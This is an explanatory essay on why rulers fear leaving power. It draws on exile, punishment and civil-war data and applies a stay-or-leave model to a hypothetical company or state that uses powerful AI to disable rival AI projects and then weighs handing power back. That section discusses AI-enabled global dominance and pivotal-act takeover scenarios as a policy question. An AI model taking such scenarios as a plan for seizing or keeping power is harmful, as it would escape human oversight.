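# Safe exit guarantees: why rulers fear stepping down, and what would let a dominant AI actor hand power back

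## Why leaving power can be dangerous

An exit guarantee is any arrangement meant to protect a ruler from punishment or revenge after leaving power. It may be a law, a foreign government's promise, or a home and a stipend abroad. Rulers want such arrangements because the army and police who protect them in office will obey somebody else once they leave. Political scientists know this problem from dictatorships and civil wars. A similar problem arises in a hypothetical case from the literature on artificial intelligence, in which a company or state uses very powerful AI to shut down everyone else's AI projects and must then decide whether to give up its dominance.

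### Amin and Gaddafi

Idi Amin seized power in Uganda in 1971. A committee of the New York City Bar Association put the number of his victims at 100,000 to 500,000, according to Human Rights Watch (2003). When Tanzanian troops and Ugandan rebels marched on Kampala in 1979, Amin fled rather than make a last stand. He spent a few years in Libya and Iraq before settling in Saudi Arabia, where the government rented him a villa overlooking the Red Sea and paid him a monthly stipend, according to Dawn's *Idi Amin led quiet life in S Arabia*. No court ever tried him. When Human Rights Watch asked about extradition in 1999, a Saudi diplomat replied that Bedouin hospitality forbids turning out a guest once he has been welcomed into the tent. Amin died in a Jeddah hospital on 16 August 2003, according to CBS News' *Idi Amin* (2003).

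Muammar Gaddafi's Libya was the first country to shelter Amin in 1979, according to Daily Monitor's *Museveni says no asylum for Gaddafi*. In February 2011 protests broke out against Gaddafi's own 42-year rule and grew into an armed uprising. NATO began bombing his forces in March. On 27 June the International Criminal Court (ICC), the permanent court for atrocity crimes, issued a warrant for his arrest on two counts of crimes against humanity. By late August the rebels controlled most of the country, but he stayed. On 20 October he tried to break out of the besieged city of Sirte in a convoy of some 50 vehicles. NATO aircraft hit the convoy, and militiamen from Misrata found him beside a drainage pipe. One of his bodyguards threw a grenade at them, but it bounced off a wall and wounded Gaddafi. The militiamen stabbed him with a bayonet and beat him, and by the time they put him in an ambulance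 he appeared lifeless. Human Rights Watch's *Death of a Dictator* (2012) leaves open whether the beating, the shrapnel or a later gunshot killed him.

In *The Price of Justice*, the political scientist Daniel Krcmaric (2014) compares these two men and asks why they behaved so differently. He writes that Gaddafi fought on although several states had offered him sanctuary. Those offers were much less firm than they sound.

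In March a spokesman for Uganda's president told the Associated Press that Gaddafi would be welcome there, which CBS News' *Qaddafi offered refuge in Uganda* reported as the first offer of its kind. Almost immediately, President Yoweri Museveni told the Daily Monitor that the story was "utter rubbish", and the spokesman disowned it. In June the Turkish prime minister, Recep Tayyip Erdogan, spoke of a "guarantee" and of helping Gaddafi go wherever he wished. Bowen's *Exit strategy* (2011) reports that Erdogan did not elaborate and had received no answer. In August IOL published a Reuters story, *Gaddafi offered exile in Burkina Faso* (2011), but it quoted the Burkinabe foreign minister only as promising to take "whatever steps are necessary" in the name of peace. Three weeks later, Human Rights Watch's *Libya* (2011) reported that Burkina Faso and Niger had both ruled out a safe haven, citing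 the ICC warrant. Burkina Faso later denied having made any offer, and Justice in Conflict's *What a Difference Actually Asking Makes* (2011) found no evidence that anyone in its government had.

Even a firm offer of refuge would have had problems. ICC member countries must hand over people the court wants, so in April American officials were already considering a refuge in a non-member country, as DW's *Refuge for Gadhafi* reports. Amnesty International (2011) announced that it would call for Gaddafi's immediate arrest if he fled Libya. He therefore had only a few hints of refuge, from governments that would face consequences for honouring them.

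It is also not certain that fear of prosecution kept Gaddafi from stepping down. The rebel leader Mustafa Abdul Jalil proposed that he resign and then either go abroad or stay in Libya, at a place of the rebels' choosing and under international supervision. A senior official in Tripoli told The Independent that Gaddafi would not be "a prisoner of foreigners in his own country". Norwegian diplomats got further. Arab News' *New revelations show how close Libya came to peaceful transition* (2021) describes a draft they negotiated, which began with Gaddafi leaving power and stepping aside. It failed partly because he refused to leave Libya and partly because Britain and France had reservations. Norway's then foreign minister recalled that the military campaign was eight weeks old at the time, which dates the talks to about mid-May, some six weeks before the warrant, though the court was already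 investigating. Gaddafi was apparently ready to give up office but not to leave Libya, and pride may have influenced him as much as fear of prison.

Two cases cannot show why either man acted as he did, and Krcmaric uses them only to pose the question. His answer is that between the two cases, international courts had made exile unsafe for rulers who had committed atrocities. *Should I Stay or Should I Go?* (Krcmaric 2018) finds that such rulers are now about six times less likely than others to flee abroad.

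### Why a promise of safety is hard to give

The best-known legal form of exit guarantee is the *amnesty*, which bars prosecution for past crimes. Libya passed one for the winners after the war. Law 38 of 2012 covered revolutionaries' military, security and civil actions that had promoted or protected the revolution. Human Rights Watch asked the new authorities to amend it, arguing that international law prohibits amnesty for war crimes, crimes against humanity and torture. The same objection applies to an amnesty for a fallen dictator.

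*Immunity* is protection from prosecution that a person has because of an office they hold or once held. Much of it ends when they leave office. Krcmaric notes that, by custom, a foreign country's courts can indict a former head of state but not a sitting one, while international courts can indict both. In practice, a sitting ruler is safe from either kind of court as long as the army stays loyal. A ruler who steps down therefore loses legal and physical protection on the same day, and an exit guarantee has to replace both.

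A guarantee of safety has to be kept after the ruler has lost the power to enforce it. Social scientists call this a *commitment problem*: a deal that both sides want fails because one side will later be able to break it and gain by doing so. Suppose the opposition sincerely prefers a negotiated departure to another year of war, and the ruler prefers a quiet retirement to a probable death. Both would gain from a deal. But once the opposition controls the government and the army, nothing stops it from taking revenge, and the ruler knows this before signing. The same problem arises in reverse when the old regime stays in office and the rebels disarm in return for concessions, because they then cannot force the government to keep its word. Krcmaric explains the old appeal of exile in these terms. A ruler who has left the country is beyond the reach of former enemies and need not rely on their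 restraint, but does have to rely on the host country.

A related idea is *time inconsistency*, in which making a promise is someone's best choice today, but keeping it is no longer their best choice when the time comes. Foreign governments that want a war to end may have good reason to promise the ruler freedom from prosecution. Once the ruler has left and the fighting has stopped, victims are asking for a trial, and holding one no longer risks prolonging the war. The governments may then break the promise even if they meant it when they made it. Krcmaric points out that, for the same reason, a ruler who isn't indicted during the crisis has little reassurance, because prosecutors can still bring an indictment afterwards.

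### The choice to stay or leave

An inequality puts the ruler's decision in one line. The ruler leaves if

(1 − q)R − qP > sB − (1 − s)L

The left side is the average value of leaving, where q is the chance of punishment after leaving, R is the value of a safe retirement and P is the loss from punishment. The right side is the value of staying, where s is the chance of keeping power, B is the value of office and L is the loss if others throw the ruler out. Both q and s are the ruler's own estimates, so a guarantee that would in fact hold has no effect if the ruler does not believe it.

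If R = 40 and P = B = L = 100, a quiet life abroad is worth two-fifths as much as ruling, and prison after leaving is as bad as violent overthrow. These numbers are illustrative; nobody has measured them for Amin or anyone else. The left side becomes 40 − 140q and the right side becomes 200s − 100.

If the ruler has an even chance of holding on (s = 0.5), the right side is zero, and leaving is better only if 140q is less than 40, or q is below about 0.29. The ruler would therefore accept a guarantee that fails one time in five but not one that fails one time in three. If the chance of holding on is 0.7, the right side is 40, which is the value of a retirement with no risk, so even a perfect guarantee leaves the ruler indifferent.

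| Chance of keeping power by staying (s) | Leaving pays if the chance of punishment (q) is below |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.86 |
| 0.3 | 0.57 |
| 0.5 | 0.29 |
| 0.7 | 0 (indifferent under a perfect guarantee) |
| 0.9 | no value of q is low enough |

Amin in April 1979 belongs near the top of this table. Enemy forces were closing on his capital and he had little prospect of holding it, so almost any refuge was better than staying, even if he did not much trust his hosts. In the spring of 2011, Gaddafi's forces were still retaking towns from the rebels, and a stubborn ruler could reasonably have put s quite high. By late August that was no longer so, and on these numbers his staying makes sense only if he thought punishment abroad was close to certain. But he may have weighed the outcomes differently, seeing little value in a life outside Libya (a low R) or thinking death at home less terrible than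 a trial abroad (an L smaller than P). The inequality is consistent with all of these accounts, which is a reason not to infer a ruler's fears directly from his conduct.

In this model, a guarantee can do little to persuade a very strong ruler to leave. A guarantee works by lowering q, and once q reaches zero, the only thing left to offer is a better retirement. At s = 0.9, a perfectly safe retirement would have to be worth more than 80, and as s approaches certainty, it would have to be worth as much as office itself. The ruler is therefore most willing to deal when losing, which is also when opponents have the least reason to offer anything.

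The inequality treats the decision as one the ruler makes only once, but a ruler who stays this month may still leave next month, so the right side understates how attractive waiting is. The inequality also treats q and s as unrelated. A ruler who bargains from strength may well get a better guarantee than one who flees at the last minute, so the strong ruler's q could be lower, although by the arithmetic above a lower q helps only up to a point.

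### The same choice after a pivotal act

Some people who work on the dangers of AI expect that several groups will eventually become able, at around the same time, to build systems capable of destroying humanity, and that one careless group would be enough to cause that destruction. On that view, a careful group that got there first would have to stop the others. A *pivotal act* is an action meant to end the period in which AI could destroy humanity; here it means forcibly shutting down other AI projects. The stock example is "burn all GPUs", which means destroying the specialised chips on which AI systems run. People disagree about whether anyone should plan for such an act.

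An online discussion of a proposal by the researcher Andrew Critch raised the question of who would hold the resulting power. Critch proposed a kind of immune system for the world, made up of much more secure computer networks and a distributed set of electromagnetic pulse emitters that would disable any equipment that seemed to be running rogue AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks a pivotal act is probably necessary, asked who would run the emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused. He also asked, "are we quite sure this world dictatorship stays friendly to its citizens?" He said he had used the phrase about burning GPUs to be frank about how frightening such plans are, and that vaguer proposals only sound gentler. Another participant preferred to use AI to make fast-running emulations of the best human thinkers, who could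 intervene more precisely but would still monitor AI progress everywhere.

It is also unclear whether the people in charge would ever give the power back. Shutting down rival projects once would not be enough, because governments and companies could rebuild the chip factories and start again. Whoever shut them down would have to keep watching for new projects and use force again where necessary. They would hold this power for as long as the danger lasted, and they would judge when it was over.

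The *stabilizing actor* is the company, state or coalition that holds dominant power because it has disabled rival AI projects. The *handover* is the transfer of that power to others. *Retaliation* is harm done to the actor, in return for the shutdown, by those it injured, whether through force, sabotage, courts or seizure of assets. It corresponds to the prison or exile that a fallen ruler faces. No stabilizing actor has ever existed, so applying the inequality to one is an inference from rulers, not evidence about AI.

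An actor able to disable every rival project in the world could presumably also resist removal, so its chance of keeping power, s, might be 0.95 or higher. If it valued dominance as much as the ruler in the example values office (B = 100), no guarantee could persuade it to leave. But a group that acted only to prevent a catastrophe could find global policing a burden and value dominance at only 20. With s at 0.95 and the other numbers unchanged, staying would then be worth 14. The group would hand over power if it believed the chance of retaliation was below about 0.19, so its safety after the handover could decide whether it leaves.

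## Estimating what a ruler risks by leaving

Anyone arranging a ruler's departure needs to estimate q, the chance that the ruler will be punished after leaving. The obvious starting point is what happened to earlier rulers. *Which Way Out?* (Goemans 2008) covers 2,130 leaders who held executive power in 164 countries between 1919 and 2003, and records how each lost office and what happened to them over the next year.

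### Rates of exile, prison and death

A *regular removal* is the loss of office under the country's own rules, for instance through an election, a term limit or retirement. An *irregular removal* breaks those rules, usually by force or the threat of it. Examples include coups, revolts, assassinations, defeat in civil war and foreign invasion. Goemans distinguished three punishments: exile, jail and death. He treated house arrest as jail and refuge in a foreign embassy as exile. If a leader suffered more than one punishment, he recorded the worst.

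He established the fates of 1,802 leaders; most of the others had died in office or still held it. Leaving aside 31 who lost office through illness, the counts are these:

| Manner of losing office | Unpunished | Exile | Jail | Death | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 1,200 (92%) | 65 (5%) | 32 (2%) | 1 (0.1%) | 1,298 |
| Irregular | 93 (20%) | 192 (41%) | 105 (22%) | 83 (18%) | 473 |

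So about 8% of the leaders who left regularly suffered some punishment, against 80% of those who left irregularly.

The value of q we get from these counts depends on whether we treat exile as a punishment. The stay-or-leave inequality treats a life abroad like Amin's as the reward for leaving. If exile counts as retirement, only jail and death count as punishment, and the rates fall to 2.5% after a regular removal and 40% after an irregular one. This choice doesn't change the decision in the earlier illustrative example, where a ruler with an even chance of holding on would leave if q were below 0.29. Both regular rates are far below that figure, and both irregular rates are above it.

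Which row a particular ruler belongs in matters much more, and a ruler negotiating an exit fits neither row well. Such a ruler would leave by agreement, though under pressure, while most people in the second row did not agree to anything. Goemans argues that coup leaders have a reason to lock up, expel or kill the ruler they overthrew, who might otherwise rally supporters and return. Since he counts assassination as a way of losing office, some of the 83 deaths probably happened during the removal rather than after it. The irregular rate is therefore a better guide to the fate of a ruler who stays and loses than to that of one who accepts a deal.

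The risk of staying in office can also be estimated. Goemans calculated how likely different kinds of leader were to lose office irregularly within five years. The chance was about 5% for the leader of a parliamentary democracy who came to power regularly and stayed at peace. It was 33% for the leader of a mixed regime, partly democratic and partly autocratic, who had seized power irregularly, and 62% if that leader started a war and lost it. If the usual 80% of such removals end in punishment, the mixed-regime leader who stays at peace has roughly a one-in-four chance of being ousted and punished within five years. A mediator can reasonably compare that figure with q, since a ruler who refuses to leave still faces danger.

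### Why the rates mislead

Goemans counted only punishments within a year of leaving office, to exclude as far as possible those that leaders brought on themselves by what they did afterward. A leader who retires peacefully and stands trial three years later therefore counts as unpunished, as does Augusto Pinochet of Chile, who was arrested eight years after he gave up the presidency. For a ruler deciding whether to leave, q covers the rest of a lifetime, so the one-year rate is too low, by an amount that can't be calculated from the table.

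Punishment rates among retired rulers also tend to understate the risk of leaving, because rulers who expect punishment have a reason to stay in office. Suppose that of 100 rulers thinking of leaving, 80 face a 5% risk of punishment and 20, with worse records, face a 60% risk. If only the 80 retire, 5% of retired rulers will be punished, although the average risk across all 100 is 16%. Both figures are far below the 60% risk faced by the 20 who stay, and a mediator is most likely to be dealing with rulers like them.

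For a frightened ruler, the regular rate is probably too low and the irregular rate is probably too high. The range between them is wide, and narrowing it requires finding rulers who resemble the one in question.

### The figures for sub-Saharan Africa

The estimate can be narrowed by region. Klaas (2016), in *It's distasteful*, an extract from his book *The Despot's Accomplice*, reports that 23% of deposed rulers in sub-Saharan Africa since the end of the Cold War have gone into exile, around 8% to jail and 5% to their deaths. The total is 36%, or 13% without exile. He gives 6.5% jailed and 2% killed for non-Western countries as a whole since 1989.

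Klaas names no dataset in the extract, but the likeliest source is *Archigos*, the database of leaders that Goemans built with Kristian Skrede Gleditsch and Giacomo Chiozza. Klaas writes that since 1989 no leader has suffered prison, exile or death in a group of rich countries that includes South Korea. Roh Tae-woo, who left the South Korean presidency in February 1993, went to jail in November 1995, so the statement is right only if the count ends soon after a leader leaves office. *Archigos* stops counting after one year, and its version 4.1 runs to the end of 2015, just before the book appeared. If Klaas used it, the African figures, like the worldwide ones, omit anything that happened to leaders more than a year after they left office.

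The word "deposed" is also ambiguous. It normally means overthrown, but Klaas uses the 36% total as the risk for any African leader who loses power. The broader reading fits better. In Goemans's data, rulers were punished after 27% of all exits and 80% of irregular exits, so 36% would be oddly low for overthrown rulers alone.

The danger has also changed over time. Coups removed most of sub-Saharan Africa's first leaders after independence. Powell and Chacha found that every first leader ousted this way before Robert Mugabe in 2017 ended up in prison, in exile or dead. Death has since become rarer. *coups norms and the fates of leaders* (Powell, 2023) reports that nearly one in five African leaders toppled by successful coups during the Cold War were killed. From 1999 to September 2023 none were, with the possible exception of Guinea-Bissau's president, whom soldiers murdered in 2009 before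 returning to barracks. An estimate based on the whole twentieth century will therefore overstate a ruler's present risk of dying in a coup.

### Opponents and places of refuge

*El destino de los dictadores tras el poder* (Escribà-Folch 2008) covers only dictators, a group closer to the rulers who most need a guarantee. It records the fates, within a year of losing power, of 515 dictators who ruled between 1946 and 2000. Of these, 40.4% stayed in their countries unpunished, 19.2% went into exile, 12.6% faced trial, prison or house arrest, and 6.2% were executed or assassinated. These shares total only 78.4%, presumably because the 515 include dictators who were still in power in 2000 or had died naturally in office. If so, about 48% of those who left power suffered exile or worse, and 24% suffered trial, detention or death. The second figure is just under the 0.29 threshold, so small differences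 in circumstances could decide whether a typical dictator with an even chance of holding on steps down.

Escribà-Folch used a simple game to explain which fate a dictator meets after he has fallen. The opposition can pardon him, kill him or try to punish him legally. If it tries to punish him, he can submit, fight back or flee. He wins a fight with probability w, and a foreign country takes him in with probability h. The opposition most wants to punish him legally, but would rather pardon him than risk a new struggle for power.

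A weak dictator (low w) ends up in court or in jail because he cannot resist. A strong one gets a pardon because punishing him is too dangerous. A dictator of intermediate strength is the most likely to be killed, because his opponents are not secure enough to hold him for trial and he is not strong enough to make them back down. A high h can also lead to a dictator's death. If he is likely to escape abroad and might later return, killing him at once becomes more attractive than prosecuting him.

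The data fit these predictions fairly well. Escribà-Folch measured each group's strength by how likely it was to topple the dictator. Where the army was strong, trial and imprisonment were more likely. Where civilian opposition was strong, killing was more likely, although the killers often belonged to a weak army faction taking advantage of the unrest. When the ruling elite managed the succession itself, the former dictator usually stayed at home unharmed. Punishment or death was also less common when a democracy replaced the dictator (18%) than when a military regime did (28%).

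The evidence on refuge is weaker. Escribà-Folch had no direct measure of h, so he used the share of dictatorships in the region, assuming that dictators shelter one another. A higher share was associated with more killings, as the game predicts. But regions with many dictatorships differ from others in many ways, and the effect shrank when the sample grew from 180 dictators to 260. The practical lesson is still plausible, because the game concerns a ruler who has already lost control. A refuge protects only a ruler who reaches it. Nicolae Ceausescu of Romania fled Bucharest by helicopter in December 1989, but the pilot faked engine trouble and landed. His captors later executed him and his wife.

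Escribà-Folch also tested whether more repressive dictators fared worse and, surprisingly, found no significant effect. A dictator's fate depended more on who overthrew him than on how he had treated his people.

### Crimes that make leaving dangerous

The economist Kaushik Basu starts from the opposite assumption, that a leader's wrongdoing does catch up with him. Basu (2023), in *The morphing of dictators*, wanted to understand how Daniel Ortega, who helped to overthrow the Somoza dictatorship in Nicaragua, came to rule like the man he had replaced. In the model, which The Wire's *How strong leaders morph into tyrants* reprints, a leader chooses during each term how much wrongdoing, e, to commit in order to win another. It runs from 0 to 1 and, for simplicity, equals the chance of staying. A term in office is worth x, a term out of office is worth a smaller amount y, and wrongdoing causes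 guilt, r(e), which rises ever more steeply. A leader who looks one term ahead chooses e to make this as large as possible:

xe + y(1 − e) − r(e)

The leader's best choice is the level of wrongdoing e at which x − y = r′(e), where the guilt from slightly more wrongdoing cancels the gain from a slightly better chance of staying. But wrongdoing in one term also lowers y in the next, because it gives prosecutors and enemies something to punish. This widens the gap between x and y, so the leader commits more wrongdoing next term, which lowers y again.

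Basu gives no numbers, so this example uses those from the stay-or-leave inequality, where office is worth 100 and leaving is worth 40 − 140q. It also assumes that guilt is 150e² and that q is twice the previous term's wrongdoing, up to a maximum of 1.

| Term | Chance of punishment on leaving (q) | Value of leaving | Wrongdoing chosen (e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 40 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.40 | −16 | 0.39 |
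| 3 | 0.77 | −68 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 1 | −100 | 0.67 |

This leader could have retired safely at the start. Three terms later, punishment is certain, although no single decision looked like a choice to become a tyrant. The leader's mistake was shortsightedness. Choosing this way over three terms is worth a total of 179 to the leader, while committing no wrongdoing and leaving after the first term is worth 180.

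Basu concludes that, for some values, a leader who planned the whole career would do no wrong. But the proof compares only those two paths. With the numbers here, a third path, with wrongdoing of 0.1 in the first term and 0.29 in the second, is worth 183, which is more than either. Foresight would therefore reduce this leader's wrongdoing but not eliminate it. Basu's case for term limits does not depend on foresight eliminating wrongdoing, because a leader who can serve only two terms has less time to commit crimes that make retirement dangerous.

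The model depends on punishment following wrongdoing, and Escribà-Folch's result on repression is evidence against that, at least for dictators who fell before 2001. The two can be partly reconciled, because international courts had barely begun their work by then, and Krcmaric's research suggests that they have since made a record of atrocities more dangerous for a leader. Leaders also act on the punishment they expect, which may be worse than the average. Still, rulers do not inevitably grow worse in office. *Dictators Walking the Mogadishu Line* (Larcom, Sarr and Willems, 2014) contrasts Mugabe, who did, with Jerry Rawlings of Ghana, who improved remarkably. Rawlings had ordered the execution of earlier military rulers in 1979, and he left office in January 2001, when his second elected term ended.

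### Five recent cases

Five former leaders whose cases culminated between 2024 and 2026 show how much the estimated risk of leaving office depends on how long researchers track leaders afterward. The fourth column of the table applies Goemans's rules to these five.

| Leader | Lost office | Removal | Fate within one year | Later events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bashar al-Assad, Syria | December 2024 | Irregular | Exile | Death sentence in absentia, August 2026 |
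| Sheikh Hasina, Bangladesh | August 2024 | Irregular | Exile | Death sentence in absentia, November 2025 |
| Rodrigo Duterte, Philippines | June 2022 | Regular | Unpunished | Arrest on an ICC warrant, March 2025 |
| Jair Bolsonaro, Brazil | End of 2022 | Regular | Unpunished | Prison sentence of 27 years, September 2025 |
| Yoon Suk Yeol, South Korea | April 2025 | Regular | Jail | |

Goemans's table would list Duterte, who finished his term, and Bolsonaro, who lost an election, as safe retirements. Yet Duterte was later jailed in The Hague, and a Brazilian court convicted Bolsonaro of plotting a coup. Yoon's removal would also count as regular, though less obviously. South Korea's parliament impeached him after he declared martial law in December 2024, and Goemans treats an impeachment as irregular only if the constitutional court later rules it unconstitutional. The court upheld this one,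 and Yoon was back in jail three months later.

These five people are in the news because they got into trouble, so their cases can't provide a reliable rate. The reasons for their trouble are more informative. Assad was convicted for atrocities in a civil war he fought to stay in power, and Hasina for the killing of protesters who wanted her out. Bolsonaro and Yoon faced trial over attempts to keep or extend their power. Only Duterte's case, which concerns killings in his campaign against drugs, isn't directly connected to holding on to office. We would expect this pattern from Basu's model, but it makes the other four cases poor guides to the risk for a ruler who leaves quietly.

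Assad and Hasina are both alive because foreign governments shelter them. A Damascus court sentenced Assad to death in absentia on 11 August 2026 (The Irish Times, *Syrian court sentences Bashar al-Assad to death in absentia for war crimes*, 2026). Two months later, Russia's deputy foreign minister said Moscow would not revoke his asylum (Noude, *La Russie ne va pas livrer Bachar al-Assad à la Syrie*, 2026).

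More than two years after Sheikh Hasina lost power and fled to India, her risk of execution still depended on what India chose to do. In August 2026 she announced that she would return to Bangladesh in December, and on 9 November she applied for a new passport. Bangladesh refused it and pressed India to extradite her instead (MK, *Sheikh Hasina’s return plan, extradition row and rising tensions in Bangladesh*, 2026). A prosecutor in Dhaka warned that she would have "no option" but to face the death sentence (Hindustan Times, *Ex-PM Sheikh Hasina has ‘no option’ but to face death sentence*, 2026). India was reportedly willing to let her go if the Bangladeshi army flew her back and the courts reheard her case (Outlook India, *Sheikh Hasina's Return To Bangladesh, India Wants Dhaka To Fly Her Back*, 2026). On 15 November Bangladesh's law minister said that his government had completed its side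 of the legal process and that the decision was now India's (Outlook India, *Sheikh Hasina Extradition*, 2026).

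## Testing whether the risk keeps rulers in power

A guarantee of safety can change a ruler's mind only if danger was part of the reason for staying. The fates of Assad, Hasina and the others show that the danger is real, but not that rulers act on it. A ruler who refuses to leave may be afraid of prison, or may expect to win. Researchers can't observe what rulers believe about their futures, so they compare rulers who face different levels of danger and check whether those with more to fear stay in power longer.

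### Fighting on in a losing war

Goemans (2000) made an early comparison of this kind in *Fighting for Survival*, using leaders who were losing wars. He distinguished democracies, dictatorships and the mixed regimes in between, and three fates for a leader after a defeat: keeping power, losing it, or losing it and also being punished. Only leaders of mixed regimes were likely to be punished after a moderate defeat as well as a disastrous one.

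Such a leader gains nothing by settling early. In the stay-or-leave example, office is worth 100 and violent overthrow is worth −100. Suppose that settling on moderately bad terms is sure to lead to punishment, so it is also worth −100. If fighting on offers a one in ten chance of victory and a nine in ten chance of disaster followed by the same punishment, it is worth −80. The leader therefore fights on, however many soldiers die. A dictator who would survive a moderate defeat in office faces the same odds on the battlefield, but makes peace because settling keeps the full 100. Political scientists call the mixed-regime leader's choice "gambling for resurrection". Goemans found that wars in which a mixed regime was losing did last longer, and killed more soldiers on both sides.

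In *War and Punishment*, Goemans (2000) applied the argument to Germany, Russia, France and Britain in the First World War. He argues that German and Russian leaders kept fighting although they knew they were losing. Goemans later wrote that the leaders' overall chance of losing office could not explain why they fought for four years, but the fate they expected after losing it could. This is encouraging for anyone designing an exit guarantee, because a guarantee can change what happens to rulers after they lose office, though it can't make the loss itself pleasant.

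The case studies depend on interpretations of a few governments' motives. Richard Ned Lebow, in a review of the book, accepted that one can disagree with particular interpretations but thought the thesis had to be taken seriously. Later work supports the general idea. *Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War* (Debs and Goemans, 2010) presents a formal model in which leaders concede more for peace when losing office is less dangerous. The model correctly predicted which kinds of non-democratic regime get into wars. Prorok, in a dissertation on civil wars between 1980 and 2010, found that government and rebel leaders whom others could blame for the war were less likely to end it or make concessions, and more likely to be punished if it went badly.

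These studies are about leaders deciding whether to end a war, but a leader can make peace without resigning. Krcmaric's work on exile comes closer to the choice a mediator wants to influence.

### Why Pinochet's arrest serves as a test

Ideally, a researcher would raise the risk of punishment for some rulers, chosen at random, and leave it unchanged for others. Krcmaric chose an event that came close to this, the arrest of Augusto Pinochet in London in October 1998. No foreign state had arrested a former leader for international crimes before. Margaret Thatcher remarked that "all former heads of government are potentially at risk". Rulers elsewhere had not caused the arrest, so it could change their expectations without being a result of their own circumstances. Krcmaric assumes that rulers learn from what happens to other rulers. If so, later arrests, including those of Slobodan Milosevic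 of Serbia and Charles Taylor of Liberia, would have reinforced the lesson.

The arrest made exile more dangerous mainly for rulers who had committed atrocities. A state that shelters a fallen ruler gets little from him, so modest pressure from powerful countries may persuade it to give him up. But those countries have little reason to press for the surrender of someone who has committed no atrocities. Krcmaric therefore predicted that rulers who had committed atrocities and those who had not would flee at similar rates before 1998, and that afterwards only the first group would flee less. The second group serves as a comparison, because those rulers should also have fled less often if exile had become less attractive for some general reason, such as a shortage of willing hosts.

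Each observation in the data is one leader in one year, from 1960 to 2010. Krcmaric took cases of exile from *Archigos*, which then ran only to 2004, and coded the last six years himself from news reports and other secondary sources. A *culpable leader* is one under whom the state has deliberately killed at least 1,000 civilians of one group in a sustained campaign. The label applies from the year the killing begins until the leader loses power. Ahmed Sékou Touré, for example, ruled Guinea from 1958 to 1984, and his government's mass killing lasted from 1960 to 1980, so he counts as culpable from 1960 to 1984. Krcmaric preferred this definition to the legal definition of genocide, which leaves out political groups and requires judging whether the killers intended to destroy the group.

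A ruler's decision to flee also depends on how much trouble he is in. Krcmaric's model therefore controls for the intensity of any armed conflict and the number of attempts to overthrow the government that year. It also controls for whether the country is a democracy and how closely its votes at the United Nations match those of Western states.

### Exile before and after 1998

The 2014 draft of the study gives these results for the two periods. The odds in the last two rows follow from the coefficients.

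| | 1960–1997 | 1998–2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Observations (leader-years) | 5,257 | 2,224 |
| Coefficient for culpable leaders | −0.074 | −2.100 |
| Standard error | 0.269 | 0.851 |
| Odds of exile, relative to other leaders | 0.93 | 0.12 |
| 95% range for those odds | 0.55 to 1.57 | 0.02 to 0.65 |

The model is a logistic regression, so raising e to the power of a coefficient gives an odds ratio. In the earlier period the ratio is 0.93, so culpable leaders had almost the same odds of going into exile as other leaders. In the later period it is 0.12, so their odds were about eight times lower. The plausible range is very wide, from about 1.5 to 43 times lower, and the published figure of about six times is well within it.

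The two coefficients have to be compared directly to tell whether the effect changed. Finding a clear effect only in the later period does not prove a change, since the earlier estimate might have been too imprecise to reveal an effect. The coefficients differ by 2.03, with a standard error of about 0.89. If the effect had not changed, a gap that large would arise only about one time in forty, so the change is probably real.

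The ratio also makes the effect sound larger than it is in absolute terms. On the draft's coefficients, a non-democratic ruler with a middling voting record at the United Nations who faced a small armed conflict and one attempted revolt had between a 2% and 3% chance of fleeing in a given year after 1998 if he was not culpable, and about a 0.3% chance if he was. Most rulers in this kind of trouble stayed, whether or not they were culpable. The ratio therefore does not imply that five out of six culpable rulers who stay would leave if the courts did not pursue them.

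Krcmaric also estimated the date of the change from the data, without specifying it in advance. He calculated the share of the world's culpable leaders who fled each year and found the sharpest break in that series at 1997, the year before Pinochet's arrest.

### How firm the exile result is

The main weakness is the small number of exiles. A standard error of 0.851 is about what a simple two-by-two table would give if only one or two culpable leaders had fled in the whole later period. If two fled, a third would have cut the ratio from about eight to a little over five, and if only one fled, a second would have halved it. Krcmaric repeated the analysis with a method designed for rare events and got consistent results, but no method can make up for having so few cases.

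In OpenGlobalRights' *Leaders, exile, and the dilemmas of international justice*, Krcmaric named Assad among the brutal rulers who clung to power rather than retire abroad. Assad held on through more than a decade of civil war before he fled. The finding is that exile has become rarer for culpable leaders, so his flight doesn't refute it. But adding him to a group of one or two would noticeably change the estimate.

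The year 1998 is also an awkward dividing line, because governments adopted the Rome Statute, which created the ICC, three months before the London arrest. In his draft, Krcmaric dismisses the treaty as an explanation because it took effect only in 2002 and gave the court no police. In his later summary, however, he calls 1998 a watershed because of both events. Which event frightened rulers makes little difference to a mediator, but it matters more for the claim that the arrest was a clean shock, since governments had negotiated the treaty in public and rulers could see it coming.

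The end of the Cold War could also have caused the change. Krcmaric repeated the test for the earlier period using only the years 1989 to 1997 and again found no link between culpability and exile. But exile is rare, so a link could easily go undetected in nine years of data. The comparison group is better evidence, because leaders without atrocities on their records went into exile at nearly the same rate before and after 1998. Any other explanation would have to account for a change that affected only rulers with such records.

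Rulers who ordered massacres after seeing Pinochet arrested may also differ from those who did so earlier. They may be unusually willing to take risks, or already determined never to leave. Krcmaric checked for this with a model that estimates atrocities and exile together, and found no sign of it. James Hollyer describes a related possibility in The Monkey Cage (2011), a political science blog. An autocrat who accepts human rights treaties makes his prosecution more likely if he falls, which shows opponents that he means to hold on. In that case, the risk of prosecution and the refusal to leave both follow from a decision the ruler has already made, and a later offer of safety might do little to change his mind.

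The study also cannot distinguish culpable leaders who refused exile from those who faced no serious threat or whom no country would accept, because all of them appear in the data as leaders who didn't flee. The controls for conflict and attempted revolts only partly address this. The distinction matters because the remedy depends on why a ruler stayed. A ruler who had no offer needs a willing host, while one who distrusted an offer needs a reason to believe it.

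### Longer civil wars

If culpable rulers now avoid exile, they should fight longer when rebels threaten them. Krcmaric tested this on civil wars, treating each pairing of a government with one rebel group as a separate conflict. For wars that began between 1998 and 2010, the coefficient for culpable leaders is −0.654, with a standard error of 0.264. On any given day, then, an unfinished war was about half as likely to end if the government's leader was culpable. If that daily chance stayed constant, the war would last nearly twice as long. The estimate comes from 94 conflicts, and its 95% range runs from a 13% to a 69% reduction in the daily chance of the war ending.

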